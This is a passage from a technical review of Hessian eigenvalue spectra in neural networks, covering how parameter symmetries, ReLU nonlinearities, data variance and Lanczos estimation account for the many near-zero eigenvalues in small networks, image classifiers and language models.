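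When s is negative, the first unit in the second layer receives −a|s| and stays off even if a changes slightly. When s is positive, a multiplies zero. Small changes to a therefore don't affect the output, and the same reasoning applies to c, which gives the two transverse directions. The four hidden units give four rescalings and the two columns of the last weight matrix give two softmax shifts, so orbits account for the other 6 of the 8 zero eigenvalues.

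Counting the ways the classifier can change confirms the total. To first order, adjusting the weights changes the difference between the two outputs by one linear function of x₁ and x₂ where s > 0 and by another where s < 0. Each function has two coefficients, so there are 4 non-zero eigenvalues and 12 − 4 = 8 zeros. With biases, the network has 18 parameters and each linear function gains a constant, so there are 6 non-zero eigenvalues and 12 zeros. Orbits account for 7 of those 12 zeros. In Arjevani's experiments, the optimiser Adam consistently converged to solutions of this kind.

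Symmetries of the whole loss explain a smaller share of the zero eigenvalues as the number of classes grows. For k equally likely Gaussian classes with perpendicular centres, k inputs and hidden layers of width 2k, Arjevani gives an explicit optimal network without biases that has 8k² weights and a Hessian kernel of dimension 4k² + 4k. With ten classes, 440 of the 800 eigenvalues are zero. Symmetries of the whole loss account for 60 of these, about one in seven, with one for each of the 40 hidden units and one for each of the 20 columns of the last weight matrix.

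### Permutation symmetry gives repeated eigenvalues

Two earlier papers appear to prove a stronger result about symmetry and near-zero eigenvalues. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2020) computes the spectrum at the minima of a two-layer ReLU network of any finite width. Only the first layer is trainable, the inputs are Gaussian, and a target network of the same form generates the labels. The theorem shows that every eigenvalue is strictly positive, although the abstract states that all but a small share "concentrate near zero".

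With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are 10,000 weights. At the global minimum, 4,950 eigenvalues equal ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.09, and 4,850 equal ¼ + 1/(2π), about 0.41. Another 99 are close to 0.25. The remaining 101 lie between about 15 and 26 and grow in proportion to the width, while the others stay the same. On a plot that extends to 26, eigenvalues of 0.09 and 0.41 look like zero. None of the eigenvalues is zero, and no continuous symmetry forces any of them to be, because fixing the outgoing weights at 1 removes the rescaling symmetry and leaves only permutations of the inputs and the hidden units.

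At the global minimum, the weight matrix is the identity, which doesn't change when one permutes the inputs and the units in the same way. The Hessian therefore commutes with all such permutations, which is why its 10,000 eigenvalues take only six different values.

Arjevani and Field, in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), describe the spectrum more accurately, as concentrating "near small positive constants". Both layers are trainable in this paper, which adds N outgoing weights when the network has N inputs and N hidden units. The theorem lists N additional eigenvalues, with a size of order N^(−½) at most. These must be exactly zero for large N, because rescaling the N hidden units guarantees N zeros at a minimum and all the other eigenvalues on the list stay away from zero. So in this model the rescalings account for all the zeros,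 N out of N² + N eigenvalues, and permutation symmetry adds none. The papers are good evidence for a skewed spectrum with many repeated values, but the wording of the 2020 abstract is not evidence for a large number of zero eigenvalues.

Arjevani's 2026 paper proves that most eigenvalues are close to zero for a wide two-class ReLU network at its random initial weights. Nearly all the parameters of such a network are the h² weights between its two hidden layers of width h. The Gauss–Newton curvature summed over those weights grows only in proportion to h, so the average per weight shrinks as 1/h. For the two Gaussian clusters and hidden layers of 1,000 units, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 90%, more than nine-tenths of the roughly one million eigenvalues lie between 0 and 0.1. The softmax shift, the symmetry that holds at every setting of the weights, makes only 1,001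 of them exactly zero.

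## Controlled experiments in small networks

The CIFAR-10 classifier with 410,880 weights has 384 exact symmetry directions, which leaves almost all of its near-zero eigenvalues unexplained. The same network would have hundreds of thousands of flat directions without its ReLUs, and Kühn and Rosenow argue that the ReLUs give most of these directions a small curvature. On this view, the bulk of eigenvalues near zero consists of pseudo-Goldstone modes, like the rescaling direction in the two-weight network, which has an eigenvalue of 2μ under weight decay. They test the idea first in a network small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue, and then in the trained classifier.

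### From a linear network to a ReLU network

The small network has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, so it has 460 weights. Its activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. The network is linear at ε = 0, leaky ReLU for ε between 0 and 1, and ReLU at ε = 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and a "teacher" network of the same form with random weights generates the targets.

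Kühn and Rosenow give the student network the teacher's weights, without training it, and compute the Hessian there. The student makes no errors on any input, so it is at a global minimum and H equals the Gauss–Newton matrix G for every ε.

At ε = 0, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero. As ε grows, 20 of these stay at zero, one for each hidden unit, because rescaling a unit is an exact symmetry for any leaky ReLU. The other 380 rise, nearly all in proportion to ε² up to ε = 1.

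A network with four weights shows the same behaviour. Take one input and two hidden units, f = a₁g(w₁x) + a₂g(w₂x), where g is the leaky ReLU, and set a₁ = w₁ = a₂ = 1 and w₂ = −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are

(2 − ε)², ε², 0 and 0.

The two zero eigenvalues come from rescaling. The eigenvalue ε² has eigenvector (1, 1, 1, −1) in the coordinates (a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂). Moving in this direction raises a₁w₁ and lowers a₂w₂ by the same amount. A linear network depends only on the sum of these products, so its output doesn't change to first order.

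These eigenvalues should grow as ε², even though the Hessian as a whole differs from that of the linear network by an amount proportional to ε. Moving along a null direction v of the linear network changes the leaky network's output only through the nonlinear part of the activation, so the change is proportional to ε. With squared loss, the curvature along v is the average squared change in the output, so it is proportional to ε². The terms linear in ε appear only in entries of the Hessian that involve at least one direction in which the linear network's output does change.

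The null directions of the linear network span a 400-dimensional space in which the greatest curvature is of order ε², so at least 400 eigenvalues are no larger than that. The same argument works for any input distribution, for deeper networks and for other activations, provided the nonlinearity is switched on gradually.

For two layers and Gaussian inputs, Kühn and Rosenow get a sharper result. They write the activation as (1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|, which splits the network into a linear part and an absolute-value part. When x changes sign, the derivatives of the linear part change sign too, while those of the absolute-value part don't. Since x and −x are equally likely, the cross terms average to zero, leaving

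H = (1 − ε/2)² H_lin + (ε/2)² H_abs,

where H_lin and H_abs are the Hessians of the two parts on their own. The next correction to a small eigenvalue is then of order ε⁴. It vanishes only if, as ε grows, the eigenvector stays inside the null space of the linear network. An eigenvalue that follows ε² without bending is therefore evidence that its eigenvector has stayed there. Three eigenvalues do bend, near ε = 0.5, and join the large ones.

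### Why the lifted eigenvalues are small

The ε² law describes what happens near ε = 0, but a ReLU network has ε = 1. In the four-weight network, the eigenvalues (2 − ε)² and ε² both equal 1 at ε = 1. The direction whose symmetry the ReLU breaks then has as much curvature as the other one, so the law doesn't guarantee a bulk of small eigenvalues.

In larger networks, the bulk is small because many directions share the curvature. H_lin and H_abs have the same trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) because the derivatives of the two parts differ only in sign. The absolute-value part therefore supplies exactly half of the total curvature at the ReLU point, so by this measure the ReLU is a large change to the network.

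Kühn and Rosenow solve by hand an example with N inputs, N hidden units and one output, where the incoming weight matrix is the identity and every outgoing weight is 1/√N. For N = 20 there are 420 weights. With linear activations, the Hessian has 20 eigenvalues equal to 2 and 400 equal to zero. With ReLU activations, the eigenvalues add up to 20. The largest 20 are each at least ½, because the linear part alone contributes that much, so together they account for at least 10 of the total. The other 400 therefore add up to at most 10 and average at most 0.025. For general N, this average is at most 1/(2N).

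The small eigenvalues in this example arise because half of the curvature is spread over N² directions. This supports Kühn and Rosenow's claim about which directions make up the bulk, but "weakly broken" is slightly misleading as an explanation of these directions' low curvature.

The same nonlinearity also creates the largest eigenvalues. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weights has a non-zero average over the inputs. This average adds one large eigenvalue per output, which explains the three that bend away from the ε² line. In the single-output example, the largest eigenvalue is at least (N + 1)/(2π). For N = 20 that is about 3.3, compared with 2 in the linear network. For large N, about half of the squared length of the corresponding eigenvector lies in the linear network's null space. Breaking a linear symmetry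 can therefore produce an outlier as well as a small eigenvalue.

### Measuring the overlap

To check the eigenvectors, Kühn and Rosenow project each eigenvector of the ReLU Hessian onto the null space of the linear network's Hessian, which they call the symmetry subspace. The overlap o of a unit-length eigenvector is the squared length of its projection. An overlap of 1 means the eigenvector lies inside the subspace, and 0 means it is perpendicular to it. In the four-weight network, the eigenvector with eigenvalue ε² has o = 1 and the one with eigenvalue (2 − ε)² has o = 0.

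Because the subspace fills most of the space, a random direction has an expected overlap of 400/460, or about 0.87. In the 460-weight network, the 60 leading eigenvectors have overlaps near 0, apart from the outliers just described, and the bulk has overlaps near 1.

The overlaps of 0 and 1 are a single finding. The 460 eigenvectors form a complete perpendicular set, so their overlaps always add up to 400, and if 60 of them have overlap 0, the other 400 must have overlap 1. The evidence is therefore that the leading eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the 60-dimensional space of changes that alter the linear network's function, which would be extremely unlikely by chance.

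Kühn and Rosenow repeat the calculation with a second hidden layer of 20 units, using 32,768 sampled inputs because the averages no longer have a simple formula. The separation persists but is less clean. The leading eigenvectors have overlaps of about 0.2. Most eigenvalues leave the ε² line before the ReLU point, and the smallest positive ones seem to follow higher powers of ε. With a softmax output on the two-layer network, the number of large eigenvalues in the linear network drops from 60 to 40, as expected from the softmax shift symmetry, and the ReLU network's overlaps change accordingly.

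### The trained classifier

Real images add a second source of flatness, unrelated to symmetry. For example, suppose the linear regression f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has uncorrelated, mean-zero inputs with variances 1 and 0.01. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. Changing w₂ hardly affects the loss because x₂ hardly varies.

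CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, but the top 100 directions hold 90% of the variance. The average variance in these directions is about 270 times that in the other 2,972. To get a clean boundary, Kühn and Rosenow partly whiten the images by rescaling the top 100 directions to equal variance and leaving the others small. They then treat the network as if it had 100 inputs.

They train the classifier for 30 epochs by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. It reaches about 53% test accuracy, which is normal for a fully connected network on this dataset. For comparison, they copy the trained weights into a network without the ReLUs, keep the softmax, and set the variance of the 2,972 minor input directions to zero. The Hessian of this linear network has 100 × 9 = 900 non-zero eigenvalues, one for each combination of an input direction and an independent output. The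 other 409,980 dimensions form its null space. By their count, 383,232 of these come from the architecture and 26,748 from the low-variance inputs.

The result is similar to that for the small network. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian have overlaps close to zero. After that the overlap climbs towards 1. A random direction would have an overlap of 0.998, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so chance cannot explain the low overlaps of the leading eigenvectors. The bulk's high overlap is weak evidence, because almost any direction would have one.

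Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the 5,000 leading eigenvectors, about 1.2% of the total, since storing the full Hessian would take terabytes. They infer the rest from what they call coverage, the share of the 900-dimensional space that the computed eigenvectors account for:

O₅₀₀₀ = (1/900) Σᵢ (1 − oᵢ), summed over the first 5,000 eigenvectors.

The measured coverage is 0.95, compared with about 0.012 for 5,000 random directions. The remaining 405,880 eigenvectors share the last 5%, or 45 dimensions, of the space outside the symmetry subspace, so their average overlap with the symmetry subspace is about 0.9999. This inference about the average is sound, but up to 45 of these eigenvectors could still lie completely outside the symmetry subspace, and the average overlap doesn't determine how small the remaining eigenvalues are.

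On images with their original variances, the coverage falls to 0.88, the overlap rises gradually, and the eigenvalues show no step at the 900th. The sharp boundary in the main experiment thus depends on the whitening, although the leading eigenvectors still have much lower overlaps than expected by chance.

### How far the classifier supports the symmetry account

Low-variance inputs still contribute to the bulk after whitening. The first layer has 128 weights for each input direction, so 2,972 × 128 = 380,416 of the network's 410,880 weight directions act only on inputs that barely vary. Moving along them changes the hidden units very little, with or without ReLUs. Kühn and Rosenow attribute only 26,748 of these directions to low variance because the linear network's architecture already makes the other 353,668 null. The ReLU breaks those linear symmetries, but low variance is still a reason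 for the curvature to be small.

In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Kühn and Rosenow attribute the bulk to "dataset-independent" symmetries. For about 93% of the directions in this classifier, low variance in the dataset is another possible explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two. Low variance isn't an alternative explanation for the remaining 29,564 directions in the symmetry subspace, about 7% of the total. The student–teacher network is the better test in this respect because its inputs vary equally in every direction.

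The 383,232 directions are symmetries of the comparison network, while the ReLU network has only 384 of its own. The others can reasonably be called approximate symmetries of the ReLU network only to the extent that the curvature along them is small. The leading eigenvectors give indirect evidence that it is small, because they show where the curvature is large.

Training also ended where the gradient was not exactly zero, and the reported Hessian leaves out the weight decay term. Kühn and Rosenow correctly observe that adding this term would shift all eigenvalues equally and leave the eigenvectors unchanged. But weight decay also leaves the data loss with a nonzero gradient where training settles, so with their penalty of 10⁻⁴‖θ‖² each rescaling direction would have an eigenvalue of 0.0002 in the reported Hessian instead of zero. Errors of this size probably matter little for the leading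 900 eigenvectors, but they matter more for any claim about which of the smallest eigenvalues are zero.

### A convolution without wrap-around

The convolutional test avoids the problem of a high baseline. It uses the one-dimensional convolution whose 201 weights have 11 symmetry directions if the input wraps around at its ends and one if it doesn't. Removing the wrap-around is a small change because only 10 of the 190 hidden values depend on the extra inputs at the edge.

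Kühn and Rosenow draw random teacher weights and compute the Hessian of the network without wrap-around. They compare its eigenvectors with the 11 symmetry directions that the wrapped network has at the same weights. The eigenvectors of the 11 smallest eigenvalues have overlaps close to 1 with these directions, while a random direction would have an overlap of 11/201, or about 0.055.

High overlap is informative here because the subspace is small. The result supports the general idea that a slightly broken symmetry leaves a low-curvature direction, but the network has no activation function, so the experiment does not test the effect of a ReLU. Kühn and Rosenow describe the example as deliberately minimal and note that networks with several layers, channels and pooling would need their own analysis.

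### Wider networks trained to zero loss

Exact zeros allow a stricter test, because theory predicts the whole spectrum. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) studies student networks with more hidden units than their teacher. A wide student can match its teacher exactly by splitting a unit into m copies, with the unit's original outgoing weights multiplied by α₁, …, α_m, which sum to 1.

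Suppose that the teacher has a weights and the student b. At zero loss, the two Hessians satisfy

H_student = BᵀH_teacher B,

where B is an a × b matrix that depends only on the shares. The student's non-zero eigenvalues are those of H_teacher K, where K = BBᵀ is a diagonal matrix. Its entry is Σαᵢ² for a copied incoming weight, m for a divided outgoing weight and 1 for every other weight. If the teacher's Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the student's has exactly b − a.

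For example, a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight might have a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 1. Copying the unit once and dividing the outgoing weight equally gives K the entries ½ and 2, so the student's Hessian has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0. The copy adds two zeros and evens out the curvature. Sareen and colleagues argue that the more even curvature helps wide networks train faster.

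They test the formula by training a three-unit student on data from a two-unit teacher until the loss reaches zero. Like Şimşek and colleagues, they use an activation that rules out unrelated solutions. In one run, one student unit reproduced a teacher unit exactly, and the other two shared the remaining unit, splitting its outgoing weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38. For shares like these, K has entries 0.55 and 2. The measured eigenvalues, including the two extra zeros, agreed with the predicted ones to within 0.2%. In another comparison after training, the trace and the product of the non-zero eigenvalues agreed to within 0.03%.

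This is much more direct evidence than the overlaps in the CIFAR-10 classifier, since training found the weights and the theory then predicted each eigenvalue. But the networks are very small, and the zeros come from spare units. Sareen and colleagues call copying a symmetry, although it maps between networks of different widths and isn't a symmetry of the student's whole loss. They also describe both extra zeros as flat directions, but only one is, as in the example of two duplicated tanh units.

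In larger experiments, students of up to 64 units learn from an 8-unit teacher. The teacher's spectrum falls off smoothly, while a 64-unit student has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. This is expected from the formula, since the student has 1,024 weights and the teacher has 128, ignoring biases. The match is only qualitative, because training stops at a small positive loss and the exact relation between the two Hessians holds only when the residual term vanishes. With ReLU, the teacher's Hessian also has zero eigenvalues from rescaling symmetry, so b − a is a lower bound on the number of zero eigenvalues of the student's Hessian.

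### Equal eigenvalues that split

Arjevani uses "broken symmetry" in a different sense to explain these spectra. He starts from a modified network or dataset that is more symmetric than the original, where symmetry forces groups of eigenvalues to be equal. Undoing the modification separates these eigenvalues into the clusters and outliers seen in the original spectrum.

His simplest example is the small two-cluster classifier whose zero eigenvalues come mostly from symmetry. With no biases in the last layer, it has 16 parameters, and its Hessian at the solutions that Adam finds has 10 zeros and three pairs of equal nonzero eigenvalues. The pairs arise because the network uses different hidden units where x₁ + x₂ is positive and where it is negative, and these two halves of the input plane are mirror images.

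With the two final biases restored, there are still six non-zero eigenvalues, but they now form one pair and four single ones. Raising one final bias relative to the other adds the same constant to the difference between the outputs in both halves of the plane. This couples the halves, adding curvature to changes that shift both in the same direction but not to changes that shift them in opposite directions. The remaining pair corresponds to changes proportional to x₁ − x₂. Exchanging the two inputs reverses these changes but leaves the constant unchanged, so the bias can't mix with them.

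The Cauchy interlacing theorem restricts the splitting further. When one adds a row and column to a symmetric matrix, the new eigenvalues alternate with the old ones, so if two old eigenvalues are equal, at least one new eigenvalue must have the same value. In this network the largest pair turns into two outliers, one at the old value and one above it. Arjevani offers this as the reason the 2016 study of Hessian eigenvalues found two isolated eigenvalues for a network trained on two Gaussian clusters.

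With more classes, the data break the symmetry. Arjevani takes 15 Gaussian clusters with randomly placed centres and 15 inputs. His reference case replaces the centres with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular ones. All classes are then interchangeable, and the Hessian of the 1,800-weight network has 960 zero eigenvalues. Of the other 840, only 29 stay away from zero as the number of classes grows, while the rest shrink in inverse proportion to that number. Moving the centres back to their random positions splits a group of 14 equal eigenvalues into 14 distinct outliers. In general, this group has one fewer member than there are classes, so the number of outliers grows with the number of classes.

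Arjevani also looks for such groups in a three-layer network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the ten classes have no exact symmetry. He finds that training makes the hidden layers' outputs approximately symmetric under exchanging digits. With a measure of distance between parameter settings that respects this symmetry, the eigenvalues for the last layers form narrow bands. Gradually changing to ordinary Euclidean distance spreads these bands into clusters. No change in the measure of distance alters the number of zero eigenvalues.

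The mechanism explains why eigenvalues cluster and why the number of outliers follows the number of classes, but it doesn't by itself make any eigenvalue zero. In Kühn and Rosenow's account, by contrast, a broken symmetry turns zero eigenvalues into small positive ones.

The two accounts overlap where ReLU units are always on, because the network then effectively contains linear layers. The transverse flat directions that Arjevani finds in these layers are null directions of Kühn and Rosenow's linear comparison network that remain flat despite the ReLU. Whether to call them symmetries is partly a matter of terminology. They are exactly flat for some settings of the weights, whereas Kühn and Rosenow's pseudo-Goldstone modes have positive curvature.

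### Networks with fewer symmetries

Researchers can also test what symmetries contribute by building networks without them. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) modifies standard architectures in two ways to reduce their symmetries. The loss stays low along straight lines between separately trained networks of this kind, even without first aligning their hidden units, and Bayesian training becomes faster and more effective. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) proposes a method that provably removes almost all symmetries without needing to identify them first, in order to keep training away from saddle points where the network uses only part of its capacity. Zhao and colleagues conclude in their survey that removing symmetries changes the curvature and the stationary points of the loss. But this line of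 work has concentrated on training and on how solutions connect, and finding out how symmetries affect zero eigenvalues requires directly comparing Hessian spectra before and after the symmetries are removed.

Removing the exact symmetries of the CIFAR-10 classifier, a ReLU network, would not visibly change a plot of its spectrum, because those symmetries guarantee so few of the zeros. Testing Kühn and Rosenow's proposal would require altering the broken symmetries instead, for example by training networks at several values of ε on data whose variance is the same in every direction.

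The closest existing comparison is between the two exactly solvable ReLU models of Arjevani and Field. Fixing the outgoing weights removes the rescaling symmetry and with it every zero eigenvalue, but with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, about 99% of the eigenvalues are still much smaller than the rest.

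## Measured spectra of trained networks

In nearly every trained network whose Hessian spectrum researchers have measured, most of the eigenvalues lie close to zero. It is harder to tell how many are exactly zero, because researchers can compute every eigenvalue only for networks with some tens of thousands of parameters or fewer, and the methods they use for larger networks blur the region around zero. But how the near-zero eigenvalues change with more data, wider layers or a different loss gives some evidence about their cause.

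### Exact spectra of small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed the full Hessian of small trained networks. Some had a single hidden ReLU layer and learned to classify 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. With k hidden units, such a network has 795k + 10 parameters, or 7,960 for k = 10. After training, most eigenvalues were near zero, and widening the hidden layer increased their number.

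The networks in the other group had two hidden layers and between 18 and 434 parameters, and learned to separate two Gaussian clusters in the plane. At every size, two eigenvalues were separate from the rest, which concentrated more tightly around zero as the network grew. Widening the clusters until they overlapped made the two outliers larger. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun concluded that the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data.

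A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, varied the number of classes. They trained networks with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units and between 4,022 and 5,510 parameters on data from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters. The Hessians of the ReLU networks had 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers (eigenvalues above 0.003), almost exactly one per class.

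The rule is less robust than this suggests. Placing the cutoff at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gave 3, 6, 11, 4 and 50 outliers for the same networks. With tanh units there was no clear cutoff, and the largest gap came after the second or third eigenvalue whether there were 2 classes or 20.

Both studies also found small negative eigenvalues after training, so these networks had not quite reached a minimum.

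### The Lanczos procedure

ResNet-32, a common image classifier, has about 460,000 parameters. Its Hessian has about 2 × 10¹¹ entries, which would take up more than 800 gigabytes in single precision. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector v is much cheaper, because Hv is the gradient of the single number ∇L · v. Automatic differentiation can compute it for a few times the cost of an ordinary gradient, without ever storing H. The Lanczos procedure estimates the spectrum from such products alone:

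1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁. Subtract from Hq₁ its component along q₁, record the length β₁ of the remainder, and scale the remainder to length 1. This gives q₂.
3. Do the same with q₂, q₃ and so on, each time subtracting the components along all the earlier vectors. After m rounds, put the numbers α on the diagonal of an m × m matrix T and the numbers β next to the diagonal.
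4. Compute the eigenvalues of T. The weight of each one is the squared first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.

A random vector has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each eigenvector of H, so the weight of an eigenvalue of T estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues near it.

The estimate can contain eigenvalues that the Hessian does not have. For example, at a = 2, b = ½, the Hessian of the two-weight network has rows (¼, 1) and (1, 4) and eigenvalues 0 and 4.25. Starting from (1, 0), one round gives T = ¼, so the estimate is a single eigenvalue of 0.25, which is the average of 0 and 4.25 with weights 16/17 and 1/17. A second round recovers both eigenvalues exactly. In a large network, the number of rounds is tiny compared with the number of eigenvalues, so most of the eigenvalues of T are averages of this kind.

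Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, ran 90 rounds of the Lanczos algorithm. They replaced each eigenvalue of the resulting tridiagonal matrix T with a Gaussian bump of variance 10⁻⁵ and averaged the curves over several random starting vectors. On a network of 15,910 parameters, whose exact spectrum they could compute, the estimated density agreed almost perfectly with the exact spectrum smoothed in the same way. This agreement doesn't show that the method can distinguish an eigenvalue of 0 from one of 10⁻⁶, because the bumps are about 0.003 wide and that difference shifts a bump by only about 0.03% of its width.

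Narrower bumps would not be enough, because the number of rounds also limits the resolution. According to Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, m rounds can resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. With 90 rounds, the limit is about λ₁/8,000. The resolution is worse for a Hessian with negative eigenvalues, because the procedure has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the region around zero.

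### Large image networks

Ghorbani and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and to networks with more than ten million parameters on ImageNet. At the start of training, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum of ResNet-32, but they disappeared within 400 steps. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, and fewer than 50 were not.

In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues in a small interval around zero contributed almost half of the total absolute curvature, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. Exact zeros would add nothing to this sum, so many of the eigenvalues in the bulk must be small but not zero. If the sum was computed from the smoothed density, the smoothing inflates it somewhat, because it turns an eigenvalue of exactly zero into a bump with an average absolute value of about 0.0025.

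On ImageNet, a trained ResNet-18 was further from a minimum than the small networks studied in 2016 and 2017. The absolute values of its negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434, nearly as much as the 0.449 for its positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found only tiny negative eigenvalues because their datasets were small enough for the network to fit perfectly.

They also found that the largest eigenvalues were far from the bulk in networks without batch normalisation, and that adding it brought them much closer.

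In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) studied VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million parameters, on four image datasets. He found a bulk at zero and about as many outliers as classes. He then estimated separate spectra for the Gauss–Newton matrix G and the residual term R. On the training data, the outliers came from G and most of the bulk's curvature came from R. R was never negligible, and late in training G could be negligible compared with R.

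This contradicts Sagun and colleagues' suggestion that R could be ignored near the end of training, which they used to attribute the near-zero eigenvalues to G's limited rank. In Papyan's networks G does have a very large kernel, but the Hessian needn't share it, because R can add curvature there.

### Language models

Until recently, Hessian spectra of language models were either of small models or very coarse. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia. Compute limited them to ten Lanczos iterations, so the estimate represents all 120 billion eigenvalues with at most ten values. Some of these are large and negative, but the estimate does not resolve the eigenvalues near zero.

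Granziol and Juarev computed Hessian–vector products without automatic differentiation, by moving the parameters a small step ε along v in both directions and dividing the difference between the two gradients by 2ε. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, isolated outliers were visible for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but with steps of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. They estimate typical errors in each product of about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻² in the 16-bit format that many large models use. Using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum.

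Meterez and colleagues resolved much smaller eigenvalues, down to about a millionth of the largest, in a smaller model. They trained a transformer with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, without weight decay. They ran 1,200 Lanczos iterations and stored the vectors, which took up 750 gigabytes, across 16 GPUs.

At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum splits near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvectors above the split lie mostly in the last weight matrix, which turns the model's internal vectors into scores for each token. Below the split, the eigenvalues fall off with rank i roughly as i^(−0.96) for G and i^(−0.65) for H, and the eigenvectors are spread over all the layers in proportion to layer size. The spectra changed little over the second half of training, and measuring them on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million made no significant difference.

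The main observation of 2016 has held: a few directions have most of the large curvature, and a great many have very little. But the language model's eigenvalues shrink gradually as far down as the method can resolve, with no clean gap between a handful of outliers and a bulk at zero.

The power law that Meterez and colleagues compare across batch sizes runs from rank 10⁵ to rank 10⁷, and 94% of the eigenvalues lie beyond rank 10⁷. The law for G can't hold exactly to the last eigenvalue, because it allows no zeros, and the symmetries of the 192 attention heads guarantee up to about 1.6 million in G, depending on the position encoding. If it did hold, even the last eigenvalue would be at most 15 times smaller than the one at rank 10⁷. The guaranteed zeros are less than 1% of the eigenvalues and lie beyond the part of the spectrum that the method resolves.

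### How close to zero counts as zero

None of the estimates for large networks includes a count of exact zeros. Each has a scale below which an eigenvalue cannot be distinguished from zero, and these scales differ widely.

| Study | Network | Method | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagun, Bottou and LeCun | 18–434 parameters, two clusters | Exact | About 10⁻⁴, from the gradient left after training |
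| Sagun and colleagues | 4,022–5,510 parameters | Exact | Outliers counted above 0.003 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ResNet-32, 460,000 parameters | 90 rounds | Bumps of width 0.003 |
| Papyan | VGG11, 28 million parameters | 128 rounds | Bumps of width 0.3% of the plotted range |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion parameters | 10 rounds | At best λ₁/100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million parameters | 1,200 rounds | About λ₁/1,400,000 |

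The first row shows that exact arithmetic wouldn't separate the eigenvalues caused by symmetry from other small ones either. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun stopped training when the gradient had a length of about 10⁻⁴. By the Hessian identity, a symmetry direction can then have an eigenvalue of roughly that size, with either sign. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would miss it, and 10⁻³ would also catch small eigenvalues unrelated to symmetry.

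Some plots use a logarithmic scale, which cannot show zeros. Papyan therefore adds 10⁻⁵ to every eigenvalue of G before taking logarithms, so the zeros appear as a bump at 10⁻⁵. He warns that a gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ in one of these plots is only the result of using too few Lanczos rounds. Without such an offset, a straight line on a logarithmic plot describes only the nonzero eigenvalues.

Weight decay also moves some of the symmetry eigenvalues away from zero. Papyan used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which would give the rescaling direction of an ordinary ReLU unit an eigenvalue of 0.0005 at a stationary point. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps its symmetry zeros despite weight decay and unfinished training, so it is the better matrix for counting them.

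### The curvature that ReLU kinks hide

Arjevani's example, the average of max(0, X − w) over a standard Gaussian X, also matters for measured ReLU spectra because automatic differentiation misses its curvature. The exact slope of this average is minus the probability that X exceeds w. This slope changes smoothly with w, and the curvature at w = 0 is about 0.4.

With 1,000 samples in place of the full distribution, the slope is a step function with 1,000 steps, each 0.001 high. Differentiating the slope automatically gives 0 for any number of samples, because the slope is constant between steps.

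Taking differences of slopes does better if the step is large enough. The interval from w = −0.1 to w = 0.1 contains about 80 of the 1,000 samples, so the difference in slopes gives 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. With a step of 10⁻⁴, the interval usually contains no samples and the result is 0, but about one time in thirteen it contains one and the result is 5.

The missing curvature grows with a network's errors, so it could matter for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which doesn't fit its training data exactly. Some of the flatness in measured ReLU spectra may therefore come from using a finite training set and be absent from the expected loss. The zeros from continuous symmetries are also present in the expected loss, because it has the same symmetries. Language models with smooth activations such as GELU aren't missing this curvature.

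### What changes in the bulk reveal about its cause

**Sample size.** A shortage of training examples explains most of the zeros in some of these measurements. For VGG11 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, G has rank at most 450,000, so at least 98% of its 28 million eigenvalues are exactly zero. For ResNet-32 on the same images, the bound guarantees only about 10,000 zeros, but the bulk contains more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues. With ImageNet or 10 million tokens of text, the bound guarantees no zeros, and the bulk is still there. These results support Arjevani's objection to scarce data as the general explanation. They are compatible with symmetry, but equally with spare hidden units or inputs that hardly vary.

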